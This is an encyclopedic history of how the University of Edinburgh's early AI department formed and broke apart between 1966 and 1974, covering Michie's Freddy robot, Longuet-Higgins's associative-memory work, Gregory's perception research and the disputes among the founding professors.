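# The breakup of Edinburgh University's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, 1970–1974

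## The department and the people who founded it

The University of Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception was one of the first university departments to work on artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence in people. The university formed it in October 1966 around Donald Michie, a geneticist; Richard Gregory, a psychologist who studied vision; and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist. They soon disagreed about the purpose of the research. Gregory left in 1970, and the university then divided the department into separate units. By the end of 1974, Longuet-Higgins had also left, and Michie had a small unit of his own. In the meantime, the public body that funded most British AI research had commissioned the Lighthill report, a critical survey of the field published in 1973.

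### Michie's group at Hope Park Square

Michie, born in 1923, came to the subject through the war. He held a classics scholarship to Balliol College, Oxford, but before starting there he joined the codebreakers at Bletchley Park and worked on German High Command codes, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Donald Michie*. Alan Turing was a colleague there. The notes for the Computer Conservation Society's *Artificial Intelligence Recollections of the Pioneers* (2002), a seminar that Michie was to have led, date his interest in AI to 1942, some years before the first stored-program computer.

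Michie was a biologist before he became an AI researcher. His Oxford degrees were in the biological sciences, as the University of Edinburgh's *Donald Michie Home Page* records, and in the 1950s he and Anne McLaren, then his wife, did pioneering experiments in transferring mouse embryos. *Mice, Marx, and the Machine*, a paper for a history of science meeting in July 2026, connects his AI work with his background in genetics and his communism. It portrays him as caring a good deal about putting research to practical use.

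By 1963 Michie was Reader in Surgical Science at Edinburgh, a senior post with no obvious connection to computers. That year he started a small research group in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square. Much of the chronology from here on comes from Jim Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007). Howe was a psychologist who came to Edinburgh as an associate of Gregory's and later ran the university's AI department for nearly twenty years, so he was involved in the events he describes.

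Computing equipment was scarce. The university's own Computer Unit, which also dates from 1963, had to run its service over a telephone line to the Atlas machine in Manchester, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Highlights of Edinburgh Computer Science and AI* (2023). Michie's best-known early experiment, MENACE, used no computer. It was a machine that learned to play noughts and crosses, at first made of matchboxes, one for each state of the game, as Williams, Galanos and Yang explain in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*. The machine moved first against a human opponent. A win, draw or loss brought positive or negative reinforcement for the whole sequence of moves that led to it, and in time the machine learned to play well. The method, now called reinforcement learning, has become a large part of AI.

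In January 1965 the university recognised the group as the Experimental Programming Unit, with Michie as director. Some lists date the unit from 1963 because they include the group's time in the flat. Jim Doran was a junior research fellow with Michie from 1964 to 1969, and the Computer Conservation Society's summary of his talk mentions the "adventurous and combative atmosphere" of those days.

Two other members, Rod Burstall and Robin Popplestone, designed POP-2, a programming language for handling symbols such as words and logical formulas. Most languages of the time were meant for arithmetic. Popplestone recalls his false starts in *The Early Development of POP*, an account on the website of Poplog, a later programming system descended from POP-2. One of his early programs built its data structures in a part of memory that the machine cleared as soon as the routine finished, so he lost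 them while he still needed them. He learned a better method from a 1964 summer school at Oxford, which had lectures on newer languages, including the American LISP. POP-2 ran on the second computer system to open in Britain that several people could use interactively at once. Howe credits the language with supporting much of the country's later teaching and research in AI.

### The Cambridge plan for a brain institute

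Gregory and Longuet-Higgins were both fellows of Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, and neither had any pressing reason to leave. In a 2006 recording for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed reminiscences, Gregory described his Cambridge years as close to a perfect life. He had the whole top floor of a new wing for his Special Senses Laboratory, with a workshop, a darkroom and an echo-free chamber for experiments on sound. His curriculum vitae, *Richard Langton Gregory*, lists work there on how astronauts would judge speed and distance when landing on the moon, and a study of a man who had recovered his sight as an adult. With the engineer Stephen Salter he also built a camera to take sharper telescope pictures through a turbulent atmosphere. (Salter's name turns up again in the team that built Freddy, the Edinburgh robot.)

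Gregory came to AI through visual illusions. He thought that many of them arise when the brain corrects for distance when it doesn't need to, so the fault lies in what he called the brain's "software" and has little to do with its physiology. If seeing depends on software, a machine might be able to run it. He had also lost patience with the physiologists, who in his view studied the retina and not the brain. Building a computer that could see would let him test philosophical ideas about perception.

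Longuet-Higgins came from a more distant field, theoretical chemistry. He published a landmark paper on the structure of the molecule diborane while still an undergraduate reading chemistry and music at Oxford, and from 1954 he held the chair of theoretical chemistry at Cambridge. The University of Edinburgh's memorial page *Hugh Christopher Longuet-Higgins* calls his Cambridge department arguably the best of its kind in the world and says most chemists were surprised when he gave it up in 1967.

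An interest in memory drew him away. In Willshaw, Galanos and Yang (2024), an interview for a project on the history of computing at Edinburgh, his former student David Willshaw traces the interest to a visit to Bell Labs in the United States, where researchers were working on holograms. If part of a hologram is cut off, the rest can still reproduce the whole picture, because the information is spread over all of it. The psychologist Karl Lashley had found signs that the brain stores memories in a similarly scattered way. Longuet-Higgins wanted a theory of how that could work, and Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, describes computers as tools for studying the brain's processes logically. Bushell, the Royal Society's archivist, illustrates his account from Longuet-Higgins's papers.

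The two men first tried to start a brain research institute in Cambridge. Gregory says this failed because the university had just taken on two other new subjects and would not take a third. They then tried Brighton, presumably the new University of Sussex, and failed again. Howe credits Michie with persuading them to join him in Edinburgh. Gregory gives more of the credit to Michael Swann, the head of the university, who "set us up" there. Both accounts can be true, since Michie had the group and the enthusiasm and Swann had the buildings and the posts. Michie also already knew Gregory's work. The Centre for Computing History's *Machine Intelligence Volume 1* lists Gregory among the contributors to the proceedings of a workshop on machine intelligence held in Edinburgh in September 1965.

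Longuet-Higgins later wrote of a "shared conviction" with Gregory that the mind could not be as tedious as the psychologists made it out to be, or as peripheral as physical scientists assumed. In the same passage, which Willshaw read out in his interview, Longuet-Higgins named Michie as one of the people who welcomed them, along with the geneticist C. H. Waddington and the linguist James Thorne. Michie's chief interest was designing intelligent robots. Any account of what he stood to gain from the newcomers is partly guesswork, but a robot needs to see, and Gregory was an authority on vision. Longuet-Higgins, a Fellow of the Royal Society since 1958, brought a scientific reputation that few people in so young a field could match.

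Gregory recalled that the Church of Scotland offered the founders a large deconsecrated church as a laboratory, but withdrew the offer on learning that they meant to build a robot, because it objected to the idea of a robot walking up the aisle. They had already drawn up plans. Swann found them an army building instead and promised to have the soldiers out within six months, but according to Gregory this never happened. The building was probably the old Drill Hall at Forrest Hill, which Willshaw remembers as the main site of Gregory's group. Gregory and Howe built a tunnel with a small railway inside it, and pushed people along the track to study how they perceived movement.

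### Three sections and three heads

Accounts of the department give its first year as either 1966 or 1967 because the university created it in October 1966, but Gregory and Longuet-Higgins did not move to Edinburgh until 1967. Histories of the institution, such as Howe's, tend to use 1966. Gregory's curriculum vitae uses 1967, as does the University of Edinburgh's *Images relating to the History of Artificial Intelligence*, which lists who headed each body and when.

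Each founder kept a group of his own inside the new department:

| Section | Head | Main interest |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental Programming Unit | Donald Michie | Design principles for intelligent robots; programming tools |
| Theoretical Section | Christopher Longuet-Higgins | Computer models of memory, language and music |
| Bionics Research Laboratory | Richard Gregory | Perception, and machines that can see |

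A single head oversaw the department's sections, though it is a little unclear who held the post first. According to Bushell, Michie was director of the department from 1966, while Gregory's curriculum vitae lists Gregory as its chairman from 1968 to 1970. Gregory said that he never learned to program properly because he had a department to administer, which he had never liked doing. He had left Cambridge, and a laboratory with very little paperwork, to get nearer to the brain.

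Nearly forty years later, he remembered a department of 60 academics with "lots and lots of money", though the 60 may well include research fellows and students.

The department taught only at postgraduate level. A department without undergraduates has a weak claim on a university's teaching budget, so this one must have relied heavily on research grants. Both students and staff had some contact across its sections. Willshaw, who arrived as one of Gregory's research students and soon transferred to Longuet-Higgins, took a diploma course that Michie's unit ran. Gordon Plotkin, later a leading theorist of programming languages, took it at the same time. In 1969 Michie and Howe, who belonged to different sections, started a company called Conversational Software Ltd to develop and sell POP-2. Howe thinks it was probably the first company in the world to come out of university AI research.

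Not everyone in Edinburgh who worked on AI belonged to the department. Bernard Meltzer, originally an electrical engineer, had set up a Metamathematics Unit in the Faculty of Science to work on automated reasoning, which means getting computers to prove theorems. Its members came to include Pat Hayes and Robert Kowalski, who both became well known in the field. The unit stayed separate from the department until the reorganisation that followed Gregory's departure. Computer science, under Sidney Michaelson, was also separate. Willshaw suspects some rivalry there, with one side feeling that it worked from principles and the other that it worked on realistic problems to which principles are hard to apply.

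### Who paid

Most of the money for university science in Britain came through the Science Research Council (SRC), a public body set up in 1965. Researchers sent it proposals, and it decided which to support. John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, called it the main funding body for British university science in his review of the Lighthill report (copy in Stanford's SAILDART archive). A group that needed computers and full-time researchers could hardly have existed without the SRC's approval.

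Edinburgh's own histories disagree about whether the SRC also paid for the founding of the department. Williams, in *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*, attributes the founding to a large SRC grant that the three men held together, and Williams and colleagues repeat this. The University of Edinburgh's 2023 timeline has nearly the same sentence but with "Nuffield" in place of "SRC", which would mean the Nuffield Foundation, a private charity, although the timeline acknowledges Williams's history as its main basis. The change is either a correction or a copying error, and none of these histories cites the award itself.

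The SRC is the more likely funder. Bushell, too, writes that a sizable SRC grant "had helped fund" the department's establishment. "Helped" suggests there may have been other funding, including Nuffield money, so both versions could be partly right. The SRC certainly paid one of the founders, Longuet-Higgins, who gave up his Cambridge chair for an SRC senior research fellowship.

Gregory and Longuet-Higgins also had other funding. The United States Air Force funded Gregory's work in the tunnel. In 1968 the Royal Society made Longuet-Higgins a research professor, a post he kept until he retired in 1988. He could take the professorship elsewhere, and did so in 1974. None of these accounts mentions a comparable arrangement for Michie, whose robot was expensive.

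### Edinburgh's standing in the 1960s

Very few places did this kind of research. Williams and colleagues name Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Carnegie Mellon University, all American, as the other centres. Gregory believed that Edinburgh was the first in Europe. *Mice, Marx, and the Machine* calls it the first university department for AI research in the world. That may be right if "department" is taken strictly, since the Americans generally worked in laboratories and projects within larger departments.

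The 1965 workshop grew into a regular series where the Edinburgh researchers met colleagues from Stanford and MIT. Michie was chief editor of the proceedings, *Machine Intelligence*, which came out roughly once a year. Gregory called the books "a sort of bible" of the subject.

Britain had little else comparable to the department. The British Computer Society had a study group on AI, but its members were scattered across many institutions. Alonso, who has traced the group's origins, lists Michie on its first steering committee. Sussex had become a second main centre by the early 1970s, and the group at Essex began only in about 1972. In the late 1960s, anyone at the SRC who wanted to know how British AI was progressing would have looked first at Edinburgh.

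## What the founders disagreed about

The founders disagreed from the outset about "the nature and aims of research in AI", according to Howe. All three expected computers to help explain intelligence. Michie wanted a theory that would hold for any intelligent system, and he thought a large team could develop one by building a robot. Longuet-Higgins and Gregory wanted to know how people think and see.

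### Michie's case for a robot

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973), Michie said the goal of AI was a systematic theory of intelligent processes "wherever they may be found". He thought the name "artificial intelligence" was a little unfortunate because it draws attention to the machines. He compared it to "aerodynamics", which makes most people think of aeroplanes, although the theory has also been useful for studying birds.

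Michie held that a theory of a mental ability was a procedure for carrying it out, plus any useful theorems about the procedure. Philosophers already had theories of knowledge and reasoning, but a researcher could now state such a theory precisely enough to program it and see if it worked. Michie admitted that the existing programs contained theories of particular subjects, such as chess endings or the structure of molecules, not of intelligence itself. He hoped to build a general theory from pieces of them.

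Michie thought such a theory could come from work on a robot that moves blocks around, even though people find such tasks easy. He argued that they seem easy because everyone is a "Grandmaster" at them. An amateur can see that top-level chess is deep, but nobody is an amateur at finding their way around a room or putting things together by hand and eye. People have practised these skills for most of their waking lives and no longer notice how difficult they are.

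He illustrated this with a puzzle of Popplestone's. A robot that can neither see nor feel lives in a world with two places, "here" and "there". It can move to either place, drop whatever it is holding, and pick up a random object from where it is. There is at least one object "here", and every object "here" is red. The robot has to get a red object to "there". One plan is to drop whatever it is holding, move to "here", pick something up and move to "there".

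Getting a machine to find this plan is surprisingly hard. To work it out by formal logic, the robot needs rules for even the most obvious facts, such as that an object can't be in both places at once and that a held object is wherever the hand is. It also needs "frame axioms", which list everything that an action leaves unchanged. These multiply so quickly that Michie thought automatic deduction was impractical even for this toy problem. A programmer could instead simulate the little world and let the robot's program try things out in it, but the simple descriptions used in such simulations fail when the world gets more complicated. So the researcher needs a way of representing knowledge that covers enough facts and is quick to use. Any intelligent system has this problem, which is why Michie could treat work on one robot as work on intelligence in general.

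The Edinburgh group began with simulations. Pat Ambler, a member of the team, recalls in *Robot memories* (2009) that they decided it would be much easier to build a robot with cameras than to simulate the real world. Gregory had a dictum for this, that "the cheapest store of information about the real world is the real world itself". Somebody writing a simulation has to think of every shadow and every way an object might slip, and program each one, whereas a camera pointed at a real cup picks up its shadow automatically.

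### How Freddy worked

The team built the robot, Freddy, in three versions. Freddy Mark 1 dates from 1969 and was a trial device. It sat on a round platform about three feet across and used small wheels to move the platform beneath it. Bumpers detected obstacles, and a television camera pointed down into a mirror set at 45 degrees. Michie's partner at the time, Jean Hayes, called it an arthritic Lady of Shalott, after the woman in Tennyson's poem who may see the world only in a mirror. The researchers used Mark 1 to develop a program they could teach to recognise irregular objects.

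Mark 1.5, which came into operation in May 1971, was the first version with a hand. The hand hung from a bridge over a table two metres square, and the table moved beneath it in two directions. One camera was pointed straight down and another was mounted to the side. Two flat plates, or "palms", closed on an object and lifted it. Mark 2 could also tilt its palms, and force sensors in its wrists let the computer work out how hard the hand was gripping, how much an object weighed and whether the hand had hit something.

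People often judge the project by its best-known achievement, which came late. In February 1973, Michie listed programs that could pack simple objects onto a small surface, recognise a limited set of objects by sight and solve problems of stacking rings on pegs. He described automatic assembly at Edinburgh as still "under study". He noted in the same article that Stanford's robot could already assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws, though only by touch. So in 1971 and 1972 Freddy was a working hand-eye system with a few modest skills.

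Later in 1973 Freddy could assemble a toy car and a toy ship from a heap of wooden parts. By Ambler's account, the researchers first showed Freddy each part in every position it could rest in stably on the table. The program found the part's outline in the camera picture and stored a description of its edges and corners. Then someone tipped a box of parts onto the table. Freddy moved the table around under the cameras, looking for an outline that matched a stored description. When it found one, it picked up that part and went back to the heap for another. If it recognised nothing, it pushed its hands through the heap to break it up and looked again.

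Once Freddy had found all the parts, it put the toy together using touch sensors and ready-made procedures, such as one for fitting a peg into a hole. National Museums Scotland, which has the robot on display, says the whole task took about 16 hours, so the film of it is speeded up.

Willshaw's memories fit these dates. In the University of Edinburgh's 2024 interview, he said the robot didn't seem to do very much when Michie applied for a very large grant to continue the work, and that it improved "in leaps and bounds" after the official inspection.

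The team's experience with Freddy supports Michie's claim that everyday skills are hard. They had hoped the robot would do a few tasks much as a five-year-old does, but found that they had underestimated what a five-year-old can do. When they taught it to put scattered pieces into a box, it then tried to tidy away the box. It is less clear how far Freddy advanced a general theory of intelligence. The program for recognising parts would work for many kinds of object, and breaking up a heap is a sensible way to deal with not being able to see the parts. But people had to show Freddy the parts and write the procedures for putting them together.

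### Gregory's part in the robot

Gregory wanted a seeing machine as a test of ideas about perception, so he could learn from it even if it failed, whereas someone who mainly wanted a robot would have been simply disappointed. A theory can sound convincing while leaving out most of what the brain does, and someone who tries to build a machine from it soon finds the gaps. In *The future*, recorded in 2006, Gregory said that he had been "incredibly naively" excited about putting perception into machines, and that he and his colleagues had failed but had learned "how damn clever the brain is".

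Gregory's ideas also helped to shape Freddy. Michie's *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990) quotes the acknowledgements of a 1971 paper by Harry Barrow and others in the robot group, who thanked Gregory for an "overall philosophy". They said his dictum about the real world had been a major part of their original motivation, and that his emphasis on internal models, the knowledge a brain or machine brings to what it sees, was still central to their work.

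The toy assembly shows how the two ideas, leaving information in the world and storing it, can go together. Freddy had stored models of what the parts looked like, but it didn't need a complete map of the heap because it could look again after each move.

Several of the people who worked on Freddy also had a background in psychology. Barrow, whose contribution Michie called central, had trained as a psychologist. Howe and Salter had been colleagues of Gregory's in the Cambridge psychology department, and Michie thought both were crucial to the robot's success. In 1973, three years after Gregory left, the Bionics Research Laboratory was still publishing Salter's work on robot arms.

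Michie had a reason to stress all this in 1990, since he was arguing against Lighthill's view that AI had wrongly tied engineering to the study of the brain. But the robot group had written its acknowledgement to Gregory nearly twenty years earlier, before Lighthill's report.

### Longuet-Higgins and the associative net

Longuet-Higgins saw AI as a tool and not, in Bushell's words, as "a worthwhile avenue of research on its own". A good argument for this view is that a program that does something clever shows one way of doing it, and there may be many others. To find out which one people use, a researcher has to start from what is known about people.

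Longuet-Higgins's group worked on small, varied projects, including a computer-assisted typewriter with very basic predictive text and programs for analysing harmony and metre in music. Even when his students used the same material as Michie, they had a different purpose. Michie's matchbox machine learned to win at noughts and crosses. Williams and colleagues describe a program by Anthony Davey, whom Longuet-Higgins supervised with Stephen Isard. It played the game and then described it in English, explaining what each move was for. Davey was interested in how a speaker decides what to say.

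The group's most influential work from these years was on memory. In *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (1969), Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins proposed the associative net, a device that stored information in the same scattered way as a hologram but was simpler. They doubted that the brain could break incoming signals down into their component frequencies as accurately as a holographic memory would require.

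The net is a grid of input and output lines, with a switch at every crossing that is initially off. To store a pair of patterns, you send pulses down a few input lines and a few output lines at once. Wherever two active lines cross, the switch turns on and stays on. To recall the output pattern, you send in the input pattern alone. The pulses pass through any switches that are on, and an output line fires if it receives as many pulses as there are in the input pattern.

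Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, his doctoral thesis, includes an example with eight lines each way and four stored pairs:

| Input lines | Output lines |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 7 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 3, 4, 8 |

Each pair uses nine switches, but some switches are shared between pairs, so the four pairs turn on 32 of the 64 switches rather than 36. Suppose we send in the first pattern, 1, 2, 3, with a threshold of three. The table shows which switches on those three input lines are on and how many pulses reach each output line.

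| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Output 6 | Output 7 | Output 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | | | on | on | | on | on | on |
| Input 2 | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | |
| Input 3 | | | on | on | | on | on | on |
| Pulses received | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Output lines 4, 6 and 7 fire correctly, but line 3 also fires, although it isn't part of the first pair. Line 3's switches are on because the fourth pair connected it to inputs 1 and 3 and the third pair connected it to input 2. The net recalls the other three patterns perfectly.

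Such errors become more common as the net fills up. If a fraction *p* of the switches are on and the input pattern has *M* pulses, the chance that a wrong line fires is about *p*^*M*, so a net with *N* output lines will produce about *N* × *p*^*M* wrong ones. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins took one wrong line per recall as the limit. They found that a large net then stores the most information when half its switches are on and *M* is the base-2 logarithm of *N*. The example is exactly at this limit, as half the switches are on and 8 × (1/2)^3 = 1. In theory a very large net can store about 69% as much information per switch as an ordinary computer memory. With a million lines each way and 20 pulses in each pattern, it could hold about 1.7 billion pairs.

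The net can also tolerate damage, because no single memory depends on any one switch. If half of the switches that should be on fail at random, a net of that size can still recall its patterns accurately, as long as each pattern has 84 pulses instead of 20 and the net holds no more than about 39 million pairs. These requirements greatly reduce its capacity.

The lines could be nerve fibres, and the switches the junctions between nerve cells. David Marr had independently proposed a similar arrangement in his theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Willshaw and his co-authors accepted that the brain might contain nothing exactly like their net. They cared more about the principle and the limits on any memory of this kind.

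The associative net shows the strengths of Longuet-Higgins's approach. It is exact, other people could check the mathematics, and it needed no robot. But it starts with ready-made patterns, so it doesn't explain how an eye or a camera gets from a heap of objects to a pattern worth storing. Freddy's builders had to deal with this sort of problem every day.

### Epistemics

In 1969, Longuet-Higgins founded the School of Epistemics, which brought together people from across the university who were interested in the mind. It was separate from the School of Artificial Intelligence, which later replaced the department and included his research group. Williams and colleagues record that he defined epistemics as "the construction of formal models of the processes – perceptual, intellectual ..." by which people gain knowledge and understanding and pass them on, a definition that doesn't mention building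 machines.

Willshaw remembered the school as mainly a discussion forum. Visitors gave lectures and stayed for a day or two so that people could talk to them about their own research. Geneticists, linguists, physicists, engineers and many others came. The professors of philosophy apparently didn't want to take part, for reasons he never learned. According to Willshaw, nobody expected the lectures to lead to a product.

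The school and the robot project organised research very differently. People came to the school with their own questions and went back to their own departments to work on them. The team building the robot, Freddy, had to make its cameras, hand, recognition program and programming language all work together so that it could assemble a toy car.

### Burstall

Rod Burstall, a senior researcher in Michie's unit, designed the programming language POP-2 with Popplestone. Ambler notes that all the programs for the later versions of Freddy were written in it. Burstall also co-wrote the main papers on the robot's vision and assembly. He was interested in the theory of computation too, the mathematical study of what programs do. He supervised Gordon Plotkin's doctorate, and in 1979 they both moved to the theory group in the university's computer science department.

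Very little is recorded about Burstall's part in the dispute. Howe and Williams both describe disharmony among the department's founding members, which would leave Burstall out. Willshaw knew him personally but had no professional contact with him, and could say little about his influence. In *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill lists Burstall among several dozen people whose letters or comments he drew on, but he also lists all three founders and doesn't say what anyone told him.

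Judging from his work, Burstall was probably on Michie's side, or at least had no objection to the robot, but his main interests didn't depend on it. A good programming language was as useful for modelling music as for moving blocks, and the theory of computation required neither. His work is not enough evidence to count him as a fourth party to the quarrel.

### One project or several

According to his student Willshaw, speaking some fifty years later, Longuet-Higgins was "really happy for" Michie to build a robot but didn't particularly want to be involved, because he had his own agenda. Willshaw said he didn't know exactly what the disputes were about, but guessed that they concerned where the department was going.

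Michie probably thought that almost everyone in the department could contribute to a robot, since it needed vision, memory, planning and language. Longuet-Higgins could reply that being useful to a robot did not make a good question about memory or music any better. Even Michie's own researchers did not all work on the robot, Freddy. They produced nearly 80 papers, books and theses between 1968 and 1973, which Michie listed under headings that included computation theory and programming language design as well as robotics. But Freddy was the large shared project, and if it set the department's priorities, research on the mind would have to fit around it.

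Michie and Longuet-Higgins also disagreed about what the research should produce. Both wanted theories and wrote them as programs, but Michie tested a theory by whether the machine worked. Longuet-Higgins wanted an account of the human mind, which required more than a working machine. If Freddy assembled a toy car by a method that no person uses, Michie would still have learned something about intelligence, but Longuet-Higgins would have learned very little about people.

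## How the department came apart, 1970–1974

Gregory was the first founder to leave. He resigned in 1970 and went to the University of Bristol, where, according to Bushell, he had secured money from the Medical Research Council for a new Brain and Perception Laboratory. In a 2006 recording, *Trying to set up a brain unit and moving to Edinburgh*, Gregory mentioned that Longuet-Higgins and Michie "didn't get on terribly well together", but he spoke much more about the cold, the distance from London, the paperwork and how he missed Cambridge. He wanted a small laboratory of his own again, and Bristol's medical school had one he could move straight into.

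Lighthill gave the trouble at Edinburgh more weight, and in 1982 he blamed it for the departures of both Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, as Agar (2020) notes in *What is science for?*, a history of the Lighthill report. But Lighthill had never worked at Edinburgh, and he was defending his own report at the time. Gregory knew his own reasons for leaving, although after 36 years he may have wanted to be polite about his old colleagues.

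As chairman he had handled much of the department's routine business, and after he resigned the others argued about who should take it over. Bushell names this as one cause of the growing friction and access to computers as another. Geoffrey Hinton, who later became famous for his work on neural networks, arrived in 1972 as a PhD student of Longuet-Higgins's. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), he remembered about 40 researchers sharing a machine with 64 kilobytes of memory. He didn't mind the small memory, because the machine could also use disk space, but it was slow, and one of his programs kept it busy for hours.

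### The School of Artificial Intelligence

The university considered giving Longuet-Higgins's group its own department, but eventually separated all the groups. It replaced the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception with a School of Artificial Intelligence, in which each group had the status of a department. Meltzer's Metamathematics Unit also joined the school. A steering committee ran the school, and its chairman, Alan Cook, was a geophysicist and so was not a party to the dispute.

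| Earlier name | Name in the School | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental Programming Unit | Department of Machine Intelligence | Donald Michie |
| Theoretical Section | Theoretical Psychology Unit | Christopher Longuet-Higgins |
| Bionics Research Laboratory | Bionics Research Laboratory | Jim Howe |
| Metamathematics Unit | Department of Computational Logic | Bernard Meltzer |

Howe recalls that the name "Theoretical Psychology Unit" disgusted some of the local psychologists. They may have felt that a theoretical chemist had no right to use it.

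Accounts differ on the dates of the School and of the separate unit that Michie ran afterwards. Even the University of Edinburgh's own *Images relating to the History of Artificial Intelligence* and *History of AI at Edinburgh* give different dates.

| Account | School of Artificial Intelligence | Michie's later unit |
|---|---|---|
| Howe | From Gregory's resignation in 1970 until 1974 | From 1974 |
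| *Images relating to the History of Artificial Intelligence* | 1971–74 | 1974–84 |
| *History of AI at Edinburgh* | 1973–74 | 1973–77 |

The School must have existed before 1973. Meltzer's group took the name Department of Computational Logic when it joined the School, and it already had that name in a June 1972 newsletter that Agar cites. The newsletter covers a research meeting by Loch Tay, where the two British groups were Meltzer's department and Michie's.

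The evidence for when the university set up the School fits 1971 slightly better than 1970. A list of people for Lighthill to consult, probably from late 1971, still has Longuet-Higgins under "Machine Intelligence and Perception", though that may have been an old address. Alan Bundy, who finished his doctorate in 1971 and then became a research assistant to Meltzer, also remembers joining the "Metamathematics Unit", in the Archives of IT's *Alan Bundy Full Interview Transcript* (2020). The university probably decided to create the School after Gregory resigned, then set it up during 1971.

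1974 is the better starting date for Michie's later unit, because the committee that proposed it reported that year. The unit also lasted well beyond 1977. Andrew Blake, a computer vision specialist, told the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he joined the unit in 1980.

### Why separation did not end the conflict

Howe, who ran one of the four units, writes that the new arrangement failed to reduce the tensions between senior staff. Bundy remembers general meetings as "riotous" and very unpleasant, with the professors arguing among themselves.

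The units had separate names and heads, but their members still met together and probably still shared a computer. Michie and Longuet-Higgins were both professors, and neither had authority over the other. Only the steering committee could overrule them, and it soon lost its chairman, Cook. A letter in Agar's notes shows that by February 1972 he was about to leave for a professorship at Cambridge.

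Howe had the difficult job of negotiating between the factions, according to Willshaw, who was in Edinburgh until 1974 and credits Howe with making AI survive there. Willshaw thought that Howe had become director of the whole department in 1970, but had no power because he wasn't a professor. Willshaw may have misremembered the title, since Howe writes only that he took over Gregory's group, which matches the university's list of heads.

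Most of the junior researchers seem to have got on well. When an interviewer mentioned "inter-department politics", Bundy said he would call it "inter-professor". Hinton remembered a good research culture in which people collaborated. Austin Tate, who came in 1972 to do a PhD with Michie, described coffee mornings at Hope Park Square where anyone could join a discussion at the blackboard (University of Edinburgh, 2024). These three men belonged to different units, so their agreement is good evidence that the quarrel was mainly among the professors.

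### The Feather committee and the settlement of 1974

In about 1973 the University Court, the university's governing body, appointed a committee to review AI. The physicist Norman Feather chaired it, and it consulted widely inside and outside the university.

According to Bundy, the rumour was that the committee would break up the School and divide it among existing departments, such as psychology, computer science and engineering. This worried the research fellows and students, who believed that AI was a subject in its own right and wanted to stay together. The research staff and the PhD students each sent the committee a petition. Bundy, who described his own role as that of "a typical agitator", said the petitions changed the committee's mind.

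He knew about the petitions first-hand but had heard of the plan to disperse the groups only as a rumour. Howe mentions neither. The rumour may have had some basis, though, because Howe writes that the committee's 1974 report recommended "the retention of a research activity in AI", which suggests that ending it had been a possibility.

The university abolished the School and created a single Department of Artificial Intelligence, with Meltzer as its head. Meltzer was already well known as the founding editor of the field's main journal, *Artificial Intelligence*. He also got on well with Howe, who joined the new department along with Burstall and Popplestone. These four were its first permanent staff. Bundy then got a lectureship, and Gordon Plotkin eventually got a second one. Burstall stayed until he moved to computer science in 1979.

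Michie got his own unit, the Machine Intelligence Research Unit, outside the department. Bundy found it a bit ironic that Edinburgh, which had the world's first department of artificial intelligence, now had two.

Michie's unit was very small. Tate was the only student who stayed with him, while Tate's flatmate, David Warren, went to the department. Burstall and Popplestone, who had worked in Michie's old unit, were also in the department now. It is unclear whether they chose to join it or the university put them there.

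Michie seems to have lost the robot Freddy as well. After his PhD, Tate worked on it with Popplestone, and Blake says Michie's unit had no robot when he was there. The split was still awkward in 1980, when Blake's boss at an electronics company advised him to join the AI department instead of Michie's unit and wouldn't say why.

Longuet-Higgins resigned in 1974 and moved to the University of Sussex with Hinton and two other members of his group, Mark Steedman and Stephen Isard. The university lists him as head of the Theoretical Psychology Unit only until 1973, but his letter of resignation is from 1974, and Hinton also remembers leaving two years after arriving. Howe writes that Longuet-Higgins "opted" to go, so the university probably didn't force him out. The philosopher Barry Richards took over Longuet-Higgins's School of Epistemics.

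After the new department's first general meeting, Meltzer remarked to Bundy that it had been boring. "Yes, thank god," Bundy replied.

### Explanations of the quarrel

Those boring meetings are a problem for the most common explanation of the breakup, that the founders wanted different things from AI. Howe, who gives this explanation, is the best witness to the whole period because he worked with Gregory before 1970 and ran a unit afterwards. Willshaw agrees, but he was a student and then a junior researcher, and was partly guessing. Williams and colleagues also describe the founders' different interests, but rely heavily on Howe, so they add little independent support.

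The new department also had varied aims. By Howe's account, its members worked over the next decade on automated reasoning, models of human thinking, children's learning and the theory of computation, which have about as little in common as robots and music. If people with such different interests could share a department after 1974, different interests can't be the whole reason the founders split up.

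Longuet-Higgins's methods had also moved closer to Michie's. Hinton says that Longuet-Higgins gave up neural networks, such as the associative net, in about 1972. One influence was the doctoral thesis of Terry Winograd, whose program could follow English instructions about a simulated world of blocks. Longuet-Higgins now preferred symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Michie's group used much the same approach, so the two men's dispute was not about how to write programs.

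Michie's way of running research may have made it harder for him and his colleagues to live with their different aims. James Fleck, in a 1982 study that Agar quotes, wrote that Michie favoured "a rather swashbuckling style of directing large team projects" with goals that could be linked to industry. Such projects need a lot of people, equipment and money, so colleagues with other plans can't easily ignore them.

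Meltzer ran his unit quite differently. Bundy says Meltzer had no tight programme and more or less let people get on with their own work. Bundy admired Meltzer and had never worked for Michie, so he may have been a little biased. But Tate, who did work for Michie, also describes him as very entrepreneurial and always thinking about applications. Tate liked this about Michie. As an undergraduate at Lancaster, Tate had written to Michie's group, which helped him with his project and then invited him to Edinburgh.

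Tate attributed the split to personality, saying that the people involved were "all very strong-willed characters". Hinton's memories of Longuet-Higgins support this. Until near the end of Hinton's thesis, most of their discussions were arguments, often shouting matches, because Longuet-Higgins kept trying to persuade him that his work on neural networks was nonsense. But Longuet-Higgins also listened, understood the work and let him continue. These memories are evidence that Longuet-Higgins argued fiercely about research, but Hinton says almost nothing about how he treated Michie.

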